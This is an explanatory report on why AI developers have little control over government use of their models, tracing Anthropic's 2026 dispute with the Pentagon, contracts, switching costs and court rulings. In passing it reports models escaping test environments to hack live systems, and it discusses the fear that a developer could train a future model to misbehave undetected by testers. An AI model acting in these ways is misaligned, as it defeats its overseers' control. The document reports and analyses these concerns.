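# Why AI developers have little control over how governments use their models, and what options remain

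## Background: frontier models in government and the idea of a developer veto

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Governments use frontier models to write software, analyse intelligence and plan military operations. Some developers have tried to prevent certain uses but have found this hard. A government that uses a model in its daily work has reasons to resist the developer's conditions and several ways around them, and the developer often cannot see how people use its model.

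### The models and how governments get them

California and the federal government define "frontier model" differently. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model has broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses cyber capability instead. Officials assess models on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models". A model that exceeds California's compute threshold but has little cyber capability would therefore meet the state definition but not the federal one. For questions of control, the everyday meaning (the most capable models available) is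 more useful than either definition, because governments want the best model they can get.

Some government AI systems are much narrower. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of the US Department of Transportation using machine learning to predict flight delays. The developer of such a narrow system has little to veto.

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. It therefore matters whose computers store the weights, which depends on how the government obtains the model.

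The most direct route for a frontier model into government is an agreement with its developer. In July 2025, according to Tsiporah Fried's Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*, Anthropic became the first frontier developer allowed to deploy its models on classified American networks. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) accepted the company's restrictions as part of that deal.

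A government can also get a model through a cloud company. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Amazon offers Claude on its Bedrock platform and Microsoft builds it into its Copilot assistant. Both products are widespread in federal agencies. Or a government can get a model through an integrator, a contractor that builds a developer's model into a larger system and sells that system to the government. Palantir, the main example, has put Claude into its own platforms, which the military has used in connection with operations involving Iran. An analyst using such a system works with Palantir's software and may have little reason to think about whose model it uses.

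Each intermediary adds another contract, and often another operator, between the developer and the user. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a government can run the model without the developer's involvement or anyone's continuing consent. Fried cites a count of at least seven Chinese companies whose advanced systems are available this way.

### What a developer veto is

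A developer veto is a developer's practical power to stop a particular use of its model. A right to forbid the use does not guarantee this power, because the developer may have no way to learn that a customer has done it anyway. The power can come from a contract, from technical access to the running model, or from the ability to withdraw supply.

Contracts are the familiar source of a developer veto. A developer publishes a usage policy, which lists the uses that customers agree not to make of its model. If the policy is part of the government's contract, a forbidden use is a breach, and the developer can seek a remedy or may be able to terminate the contract. *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (Built In, 2026) observes that vendors of ordinary cloud software routinely negotiate such limits. A government can avoid them by insisting on an "any lawful use" clause,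 which lets it use the model for any lawful purpose, even one the usage policy forbids.

Technical power lets a developer limit how a model is used without anyone's agreement at the moment of use. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, and that training stays in the weights wherever the model runs. It can also add a safety layer, which is software such as filters and monitors that can flag or block requests and outputs. But a safety layer works only if someone runs it, and on a customer's own network that may be the customer.

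Withdrawal is the least selective option. A developer can cut off service, let a contract lapse or hold back its next model, but any of these tends to stop harmless uses along with the objectionable one. Something similar happened for different reasons in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to Fried, it had no way to sort users by nationality in real time. A developer that objects to one use among thousands inside a defence ministry may also have to choose between cutting off every use and allowing them all.

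The main test of a developer veto is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which began in early 2026 when the company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the US government exclude a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds.

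Whether a private company should have a veto is a separate question from whether it has one. Fried sets out the case against giving companies a veto. Phrases like "human in the loop" have no settled technical meaning, and democracies normally leave such judgements to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every vendor had its own policy, an operation might comply with one supplier's rules while breaking another's, and commanders would discover the conflict when it could do the most harm. A supplier that can suspend service in a crisis also has leverage over the state, however good its motives. According to Fried, Anthropic holds that developers cannot disclaim responsibility for what customers do with their systems.

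Goodwin and Salem are also critical of corporate discretion, but they note that only the company's resolve, unsupported by any law or oversight body, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. This is awkward for the democratic objection, which seems strongest where a public body has decided the question. If none has, removing the company's veto leaves the decision to whichever officials run the procurement.

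### Two senses of "critical infrastructure"

Participants in this debate often say that AI has become critical infrastructure, and they can mean two quite different things by it.

One is the legal category of critical infrastructure, which Congress defined in 2001 in 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), *Critical infrastructures protection*. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The definition remains in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and it depends on the predicted consequences of a loss. It has also been applied broadly. By 2006 the federal database of critical assets had grown to 77,069 entries, and government inspectors found petting zoos and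 water parks among them.

In practice, officials work through 16 designated sectors, such as energy and communications, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates. CISA has proposed four tests for adding a sector. The candidate must be a set of assets with a common function; its disruption must be debilitating; existing rules must fail to manage its sector-wide risks; and the coordination that comes with designation must be useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets these tests. But a plausible case may not be enough. According to the group's report, advocates made one for space systems in 2023 and did not win a designation.

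As of late November 2026, AI had not been designated a critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation was asking the President for the designation in August, and *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) described industry groups as still pushing for it on 20 November. Bob Kolasky, who once directed CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to get the status eventually, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, thought frontier models might come under an existing sector such as information technology.

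They might also be added one company at a time. Hayden noted that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors, and the agency's acting director has spoken of moving away from broad sectors towards the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, as GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports. By November CISA had chosen about 100 vital companies for security talks, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026).

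The designation would affect a developer's veto less than its name suggests. It gives a company incident response, threat intelligence and security software, often free of charge, but does not in itself oblige the company to keep supplying anyone. The government's power to give orders to infrastructure owners comes from separate statutes, often with their own definitions. For example, Congress passed a law about the grid that lets the Secretary of Energy order operators of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures, but only during a declared grid security emergency.

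In the phrase's other, looser sense, which requires no official's signature, a system is critical if its sudden loss would do serious harm. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) uses roughly this sense when it describes AI as becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. This kind of criticality is a matter of degree and depends on the user, so the same model might be indispensable to one military command and only a convenience to a neighboring office.

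The looser sense is the one that matters for a veto, because it determines how much a government stands to lose when a developer refuses. The two senses are easy to confuse. Even if an agency cannot manage without a model, the government gains no new legal power over the developer.

### What "before maturity" means

Frontier models can be powerful while still being immature. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found thousands of high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities. A technology is mature, in the sense that matters here, when engineers can predict its behaviour, tests can establish whether it is fit for a given job, and the law governing that job accounts for it, and frontier models fall short on all three counts.

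Frontier models' behaviour depends heavily on context, and the same request can produce different answers on different occasions. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that this makes it difficult to tell from a model's ordinary operation when it has deteriorated. Unlike a failed pump, which stops pumping, a model that has got worse or that an attacker has tampered with may go on producing fluent and plausible answers.

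Testing helps less than one would hope, because models used in a war or a welfare office meet situations that the tests did not include. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. That standard is a goal and doesn't show how far current tests fall below it. CyberScoop notes that models have escaped their test environments and hacked live systems on the internet, which means that the testers had not foreseen what their tests would set off.

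Human reviewers don't reliably make up for a system's shortcomings either. A review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military found that people's oversight gets worse once an automated system has offered them an answer. The review is from 2012, so it covers much simpler tools, but it is hard to see why more articulate ones would make people more vigilant.

Much of the law predates these uses or avoids regulating them. California's statute requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their models but excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access to models with strong cyber capabilities but does not restrict what agencies may do with them. Goodwin and Salem worry that decisions about use are shifting into procurement, which is subject to few of rulemaking's requirements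 for public notice and comment. Because little law governs some of the disputed uses, a promise to use a model only lawfully does little to limit them.

Adopters have been aware of the technical problems. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that do not reliably do what people intend.

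### The argument in outline

The case for thinking that developers end up with little control runs as follows.

1. Governments adopt frontier models before the models are mature, because they judge delay to be the greater danger.
2. Agencies then come to depend on them. Staff, software and procedures settle around a particular model, and the switching cost (the money, time and lost performance that a customer bears when it replaces one supplier with another) goes up.
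3. Once a model is in place, its developer can see little of what users do with it and can block less, especially where a cloud company, an integrator or the government itself runs the system.
4. Contract terms do not make up for the missing access. They may be vague, the government may bargain them away, and a breach that nobody outside can see is one that nobody outside can enforce against.
5. A developer that refuses anyway has to deal with a state that can cancel its contracts, exclude it from others, perhaps compel it, and increasingly influence which models it releases and to whom.
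6. Other developers are willing to supply what one refuses, so that a refusal costs the company a good deal and changes the government's conduct very little.

These steps are partly independent. A developer with good technical access could keep a veto under a badly drafted contract. A well-drafted contract is of some use even to a developer that can't see how its model is used, provided that someone who can see is willing to report it. Limited access and weak terms each remove one source of the veto. State pressure and rivals willing to take the developer's place mostly weaken the remaining source, the threat to withdraw.

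The claims that governments depend on developers and that rivals can easily replace a developer are also in tension. Dependence should strengthen a developer, since a customer that cannot do without its supplier normally has to listen to it. But if rivals can step in easily, the customer was never very dependent on that developer. Both claims can hold if governments depend on having some frontier model, but depend on a particular one only for a while. The phase-out of Anthropic's products fits this explanation. The administration gave most agencies six months, which suggests that officials thought replacement feasible but not immediate. A developer's leverage would then last about as long as the switch takes. If switching takes years, or if rivals insist on the same limits, developers have more control than the argument implies.

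## How governments come to depend on models before they are reliable

The fullest public record of a government coming to depend on a frontier model is a court ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin issued it in August 2026, deciding most of Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from government work. The ruling opens with an account of the facts, most of which neither side disputed, covering about two years from the first agencies' use of Claude to the order to remove it.

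### From pilot to daily use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Energy bought it the same year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Vincent (2026), in a DefenseScoop article on Anthropic's court challenge, reports that Claude was the first frontier model on classified government networks and reached them through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Fried dates Anthropic's admission to classified networks to July 2025, but that is probably when the company made its direct agreement with the Pentagon, and the model itself seems to have arrived earlier.

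The government granted Anthropic security approvals while it was using Claude. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, authorised Claude under FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services. The authorisation was at the highest levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified work. Reviews like these mainly establish whether a supplier can keep secrets and protect data, so a supplier could pass them with a model that is often wrong.

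In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI got prototype deals at the same time, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Using more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept sued to obtain, Biddle (2026) found in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. A buyer can in principle drop a prototype when the trial ends, but this gets harder once people are using it for real work. In August 2025, the General Services Administration and Anthropic announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

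Much of the spread was indirect. Besides the Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products that contain Claude, the government bought goods and services that contractors had made with Anthropic's tools. Goodwin and Salem say the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is the hardest to trace. Nobody can readily tell afterwards that software was written with it, and even a contractor that can vouch for its own code can't do so for every outside component in it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to remove all trace of a supplier, but it gives the supplier little leverage, because finished code keeps working whether or not Anthropic approves of its use.

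The Pentagon asked Anthropic for new terms only after Claude was better established on classified networks than any rival. In autumn 2025, the two began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide AI portal, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, regrets that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The other three companies had held contracts since July 2025, so he presumably meant that their models were not yet doing comparable classified work.

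### What it took to remove Claude

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Most civilian agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the AI service it runs for other agencies. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. Homeland Security officials asked for firewall blocks.

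Some agencies found the order harder to carry out. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it didn't yet know what relied on the model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

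The Pentagon got longer to stop using Anthropic's products. Trump's order allowed departments like it a six-month phase-out, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every component 180 days, or until 1 September, to remove the products from all systems and networks. The instruction also applied to defence contractors. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. But in mid-March, two weeks after formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the military was still using its products in operations in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

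On 10 September, more than six months after the President's order, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said the work on Palantir's platforms had moved months earlier. Those platforms include the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine battlefield data and identify targets. He expected the rest to be finished by 30 September.

No independent source appears to have confirmed that the Pentagon met that date. Michael, the official in charge of the move, was making a forecast. His 90% is also hard to interpret because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth of a migration may well be the hardest.

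Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. On 26 March Judge Lin issued an injunction suspending the orders against Anthropic. It left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a designation under another statute stayed in force. Officials could therefore have slowed the switch without breaking the President's order, but they carried on.

Demand for Anthropic's models continued elsewhere in government. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through a reseller in May and again in July. The Energy Department's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model while the rest of the department was removing Claude.

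Some of the disruption fell on contractors. According to the district court, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court of terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and said their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

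These events suggest that agencies depended on the model to very different degrees. An agency whose staff mostly typed questions into a chat window could stop using it in an afternoon and lose some convenience. The Pentagon needed at least half a year because it had built the model into software that its commands used in wartime. But it replaced most of the model in that time, during a war, and Michael maintains that Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT models, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The episode still looks more like temporary dependence on one supplier than permanent capture.

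### Switching costs and the hold-up problem

Switching a government agency to a different frontier model involves rewriting the software that sends requests to the model, retraining staff, and getting new approvals. Approvals can be slow, and a rival starting from nothing would face something like the 18 months of vetting that Anthropic went through. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new model before they approve it for operations, so changing suppliers means repeating those tests for each task.

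Economists call the resulting danger the hold-up problem. After one party makes an investment that is valuable only within a particular relationship, the other can demand better terms, because the investor would lose the investment by walking away. An investor who foresees this may invest less, insist on a long contract, or keep a second supplier.

In an example with made-up numbers, a state values supplier A's model at 100 and supplier B's at 90. Switching from one to the other after integration costs 60. Before integration the 60 doesn't matter, because the state has to install a model either way.

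| | Value of staying with A | Value of going to B | Cost to the state if A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After integration | 100 | 90 − 60 = 30 | 70 |

Suppose A now insists on a restriction that reduces its model's value to the state by 40, to 60. Before integration, the state would pick B instead. After integration, B is worth only 30 to the state, so it accepts the restriction. Integration should therefore strengthen A, which can impose any condition that reduces its model's value to the state by less than 70.

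Something similar happened in the real dispute. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about draft contract language, writing that "we are very close here". This suggests that the government had something to lose if Anthropic refused. Yet Anthropic didn't get its terms, and the earlier example leaves out three conditions that can reverse the result.

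A may be unable to cut supply because its model runs on the state's own computers and A can't switch it off. If A then refuses, the state keeps its 100 and loses nothing until it wants a newer model. Anthropic was in this position, as the district court found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems. A could still withhold its next model. If that model would be worth 120 to the state, withholding it would deprive the state of at most 20, and less if B has improved in the meantime.

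The state may also be able to compel A. Suppose that doing so would bring the state a loss of 15 through litigation and political trouble. Before integration, the state wouldn't compel A, because A's refusal means a loss of only 10. After integration, refusal means a loss of 70, so compulsion is the better option. The dependence that should strengthen A therefore also gives the state a reason to use force. On 24 February Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government direct private production for national defence.

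Finally, the state may be able to damage A's other business. If it can cost A 300 elsewhere, A will hold out only if it values the restriction at more than 300, however badly the state needs the model. Anthropic told the court that the full measures against it could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Even if "multiple billions" means only two, the feared loss was ten times the agreement's maximum value. The injunction prevented most of that loss, but Anthropic had to decide whether to hold out before it knew the court would grant one.

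These conditions make a refusal much less likely to get a company what it wants. They don't determine what a company will do, since Anthropic refused anyway.

The state can also prepare for the next refusal by keeping B installed alongside A. Its loss from switching might then fall from 60 to 10, and its loss from A's refusal from 70 to 20. The Pentagon is doing roughly this. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported the two additions to GenAI.mil on 31 August, and Michael calls having several models the main lesson of the episode. A developer may therefore be able to use the leverage it gains from being first only once.

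### How unreliable the models still are

The Pentagon did not get a mature technology by changing suppliers. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, so by its own account the other models are at least as risky.

During Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon, Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said the company's restrictions followed from what it knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". According to an account that the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable". Anthropic had reason to stress the limits because they supported its position, but companies rarely argue at length that their product isn't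 good enough for a willing buyer.

According to the district court, neither side in the lawsuit disputed that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgements in their training data. The risk is greater when a model works as an agent, taking actions with software tools instead of only answering questions, and has little or no human supervision. Anthropic's usage policy therefore rules out some applications for which, the company says, Claude "has not been developed or is not ready".

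A government in a hurry may commit itself to a model before it discovers such faults. Michael praised Grok to reporters for being much faster than its rivals. Users notice speed on the first day, but mistaken judgements take longer to find. A department that has to replace a supplier within six months will be tempted to choose a model for the qualities it can notice quickly.

Tests of commercial models are only a partial guide to how government versions will behave. For example, the public Claude's test scores are weak evidence about Claude Gov, which has different safeguards.

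How people use a model matters even more. One official complained to Vincent in September that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. People who only ask a chatbot questions can still get wrong answers, but they avoid most of the failures that agents cause. This protection may not last, since members of the GenAI.mil task force were already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Once agents are common, even a low failure rate adds up. If agents failed at a hypothetical 1% of tasks, an office running 1,000 tasks a week would have ten failures to find.

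A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, although Michael's memorandum justifying the designation raised the fear that Claude might "degrade" over time. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon tests each replacement on prompts that imitate real work, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. This helps reliability because the tests can catch a model that does familiar tasks badly, though not one that fails only at unfamiliar ones.

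### The case for adopting early

Many officials would reply that a technology matures through use. Laboratory tests can't anticipate everything a large department does, so faults come to light only when people try the system on real work, which is also the only way they learn to use it. One official told Vincent about an order requiring staff to run every product through AI at least once before presenting it, partly to force them to learn "a different skill".

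In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Nobody at the agency seems to have thought the refusals were malicious, and the mismatch between the model and the agency's work probably would not have been discovered if the agency had waited for a mature product.

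Delay also does harm. The official who complained about GenAI.mil pays privately for Claude and claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and much of the gap probably comes from the government systems' lack of agents and email access, not from the model. But if the estimate is even partly right, cautious departments are wasting a lot of skilled people's time. In a war the harm could be worse. Michael's complaint about relying on one supplier was that soldiers would suffer if its model fell behind.

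This argument is strongest where mistakes are obvious and someone can correct them. The CDC's staff knew at once that Claude had refused a prompt. An analyst who gets a plausible but false summary of an intercepted conversation may never find out, in which case nobody learns from the error. Someone who can fix a fault also has to hear about it. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it learns from classified use only what the Pentagon chooses to report. And since each new model replaces the last one completely, some of what users have learned about the old model's weaknesses will be out of date.

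The case for early adoption also doesn't justify relying on a single supplier. If the Pentagon had brought two models onto its classified networks in 2025, its staff would have learned at least as much about using AI. It would have had to pay for the second installation up front, but Anthropic's refusal in 2026 would have harmed it far less.

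## What a developer can see and stop once a model is delivered

Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude because it ran on computers Anthropic did not control. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can read requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. When the model moves to someone else's computers, the developer loses most of these abilities to whoever runs it.

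### Forms of delivery

The table gives the usual arrangement for each form of delivery. Contracts can change the details, for example by letting a developer see some of a cloud customer's logs.

| Form of delivery | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can update the model | Who can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The customer and the developer | The developer | The developer |
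| Government cloud run by a third party | The cloud company | The customer and perhaps the cloud company | The developer supplies new versions; the cloud company and the customer decide whether to install them | The cloud company or the customer |
| Closed classified network | The government or its contractor | The government and cleared contractors | The developer supplies new versions; the government tests and approves them | The government |
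| Openly released weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy |

On a government cloud, the developer depends on the cloud company's cooperation. It can ask the cloud company to suspend a customer, or it can stop licensing the model to the cloud company altogether. But the cloud company has its own contract with the government, often for much more than one model, and may not want to risk that contract over the developer's usage policy.

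A developer normally has no connection to a closed classified network that would let it watch how its model is used or intervene, and Anthropic's Top Secret clearance didn't change this. A security officer would regard such a connection as a security vulnerability.

Open release leaves the developer with the least control. It can publish a better model later, but it can't recall the old one.

A developer can use several of these forms at once, as Anthropic did, so it may be able to monitor a student on its commercial service much more closely than a military planner on a classified network, although the planner could do far more harm.

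### What the court record shows about Claude Gov

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requiring users to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections.

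Anthropic's only role in deploying Claude Gov is to hand the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It doesn't run or supervise the tests that follow, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. It has no access to the model or its prompts afterwards.

Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that records a risk score for each prompt. The tool can't block a request or affect the model's answer, and Anthropic can't read the scores, even though they might show that somebody was breaking its usage policy.

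The remaining control is Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still contained the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute. The district court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

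Much of this account comes from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector. They had a reason to make the company sound powerless, since the government was calling it a danger to military systems. But the Pentagon had the model on its own networks, and its engineers could have contradicted them. The Pentagon offered no such evidence, which makes the findings fairly solid. The findings also put Anthropic in an awkward position, because its best proof that it was harmless was that it couldn't enforce its own rules.

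Training is the only protection that keeps working after delivery. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. These cases presumably include the CDC's refused prompts, though the CDC was using the commercial model. Anthropic has to set such restrictions before delivery, so it can't use them to stop a particular mission it hears about later.

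### The claim that Anthropic could intervene in mid-operation

The Pentagon gave a very different account when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In his memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt its red lines had been crossed. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

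A week later he had dropped the claim. His next declaration, on 24 March, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model, and the government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could have interfered with a running model. Because the government no longer claimed to have such evidence, she treated it as having conceded that the risk of such interference was "entirely unfounded". She also took the government's change of position as a sign that its official reasons were a pretext.

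The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by training it to misbehave in ways that testers would miss. This didn't persuade Judge Lin either. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. She added that many of the Pentagon's other software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

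The appeals judges took the worry about future models more seriously. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about "the kill switch in real time" and consider that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

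In September the appeals court upheld a separate designation of Anthropic under a broader statute. Anthropic had denied having a kill switch. The court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't go on using AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This reasoning concerns future versions, so it doesn't contradict Judge Lin's finding about the model already running. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

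The judges' worry about secret sabotage is reasonable, since a test can only catch behaviour that it triggers. But secret sabotage would be useless as a veto, because a company that wants a customer to respect a limit has to tell the customer about it. A customer that knows about a new restriction can test for it and decline the version that contains it. Training gives a developer open influence over a government only if the government wants the new model enough to accept its restrictions.

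### How an integrator adds distance

Many of the Pentagon's users reached Claude through Palantir's software, so another company stood between them and Anthropic. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy and were bound by it, while the Pentagon had its own contract with Palantir. If an officer used Claude for something the policy prohibited, Anthropic would probably have complained first to a business partner it relied on for access to the military.

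The integrator also designs the model's tasks. Suppose a targeting system asks a model, in separate requests, first to summarise intercepted messages, then to extract the place names, and finally to sort a list of buildings by how recently someone visited them. None of these requests mentions an attack. Even a developer that could read all of them might see only routine office work, because the purpose lies in the integrator's software and its users' intentions.

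The best-known example is the American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Reuters in February, that the military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir.

An Anthropic executive reportedly asked about the use of the company's technology in an operation, but accounts of the question differ. Michael told the district court that an unnamed executive had raised with a software contractor whether the use was proper. Bot Mutiny says that Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Maduro, though the company suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. The D.C. Circuit described the episode as a dispute over whether the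 contract's prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation.

Judge Lin, more cautiously, noted that the government's record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither side disputed that, before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Dario Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in that situation. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

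If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic wasn't attempting a veto. The episode still shows how little a developer in its position can see or do. The company couldn't see the prompts, so it must have learned about the operation from other people, and all it could do next was ask its partner a question. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Both the Pentagon and the appeals court cited the episode in support of excluding the company, so other developers may conclude that it's safer not to ask.

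Asking the developer's permission for each use would hardly be practical in a fast campaign. Fudan University reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May that the military had used Palantir's Maven system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes, though the figure covers all of Maven, not just Claude's part in it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He presented this as a demand for a role in operational decisions, while Judge Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Either way, such calls could cover only a few unusual cases, and Anthropic would have depended on the Pentagon to make them.

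It isn't much easier for a developer to find out afterwards how its model was used. An explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people on 28 February, possibly during strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard site. Fudan University declines to attribute the deaths to Maven or any AI model because the public evidence is insufficient. A developer without access to the prompts or the military's records couldn't settle the question either. The university's analysis says responsibility for such a strike might be shared by many parties, from the developer, cloud company and integrator to the operator and commander. Without detailed logs, each of them can blame someone else.

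### The next version

A developer that can't control a model already in use can still withhold the next one. The old model falls behind as rivals improve and adversaries adapt. Axios reported that a speaker at the May hearing said AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". A customer that wants to keep up therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

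The government's interest in Mythos suggests that this leverage is real. On 17 April, seven weeks after the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the new model. According to news reports from around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules under which agencies could start using it. But Anthropic did not get its two restrictions back, and the district court recorded no concession on either.

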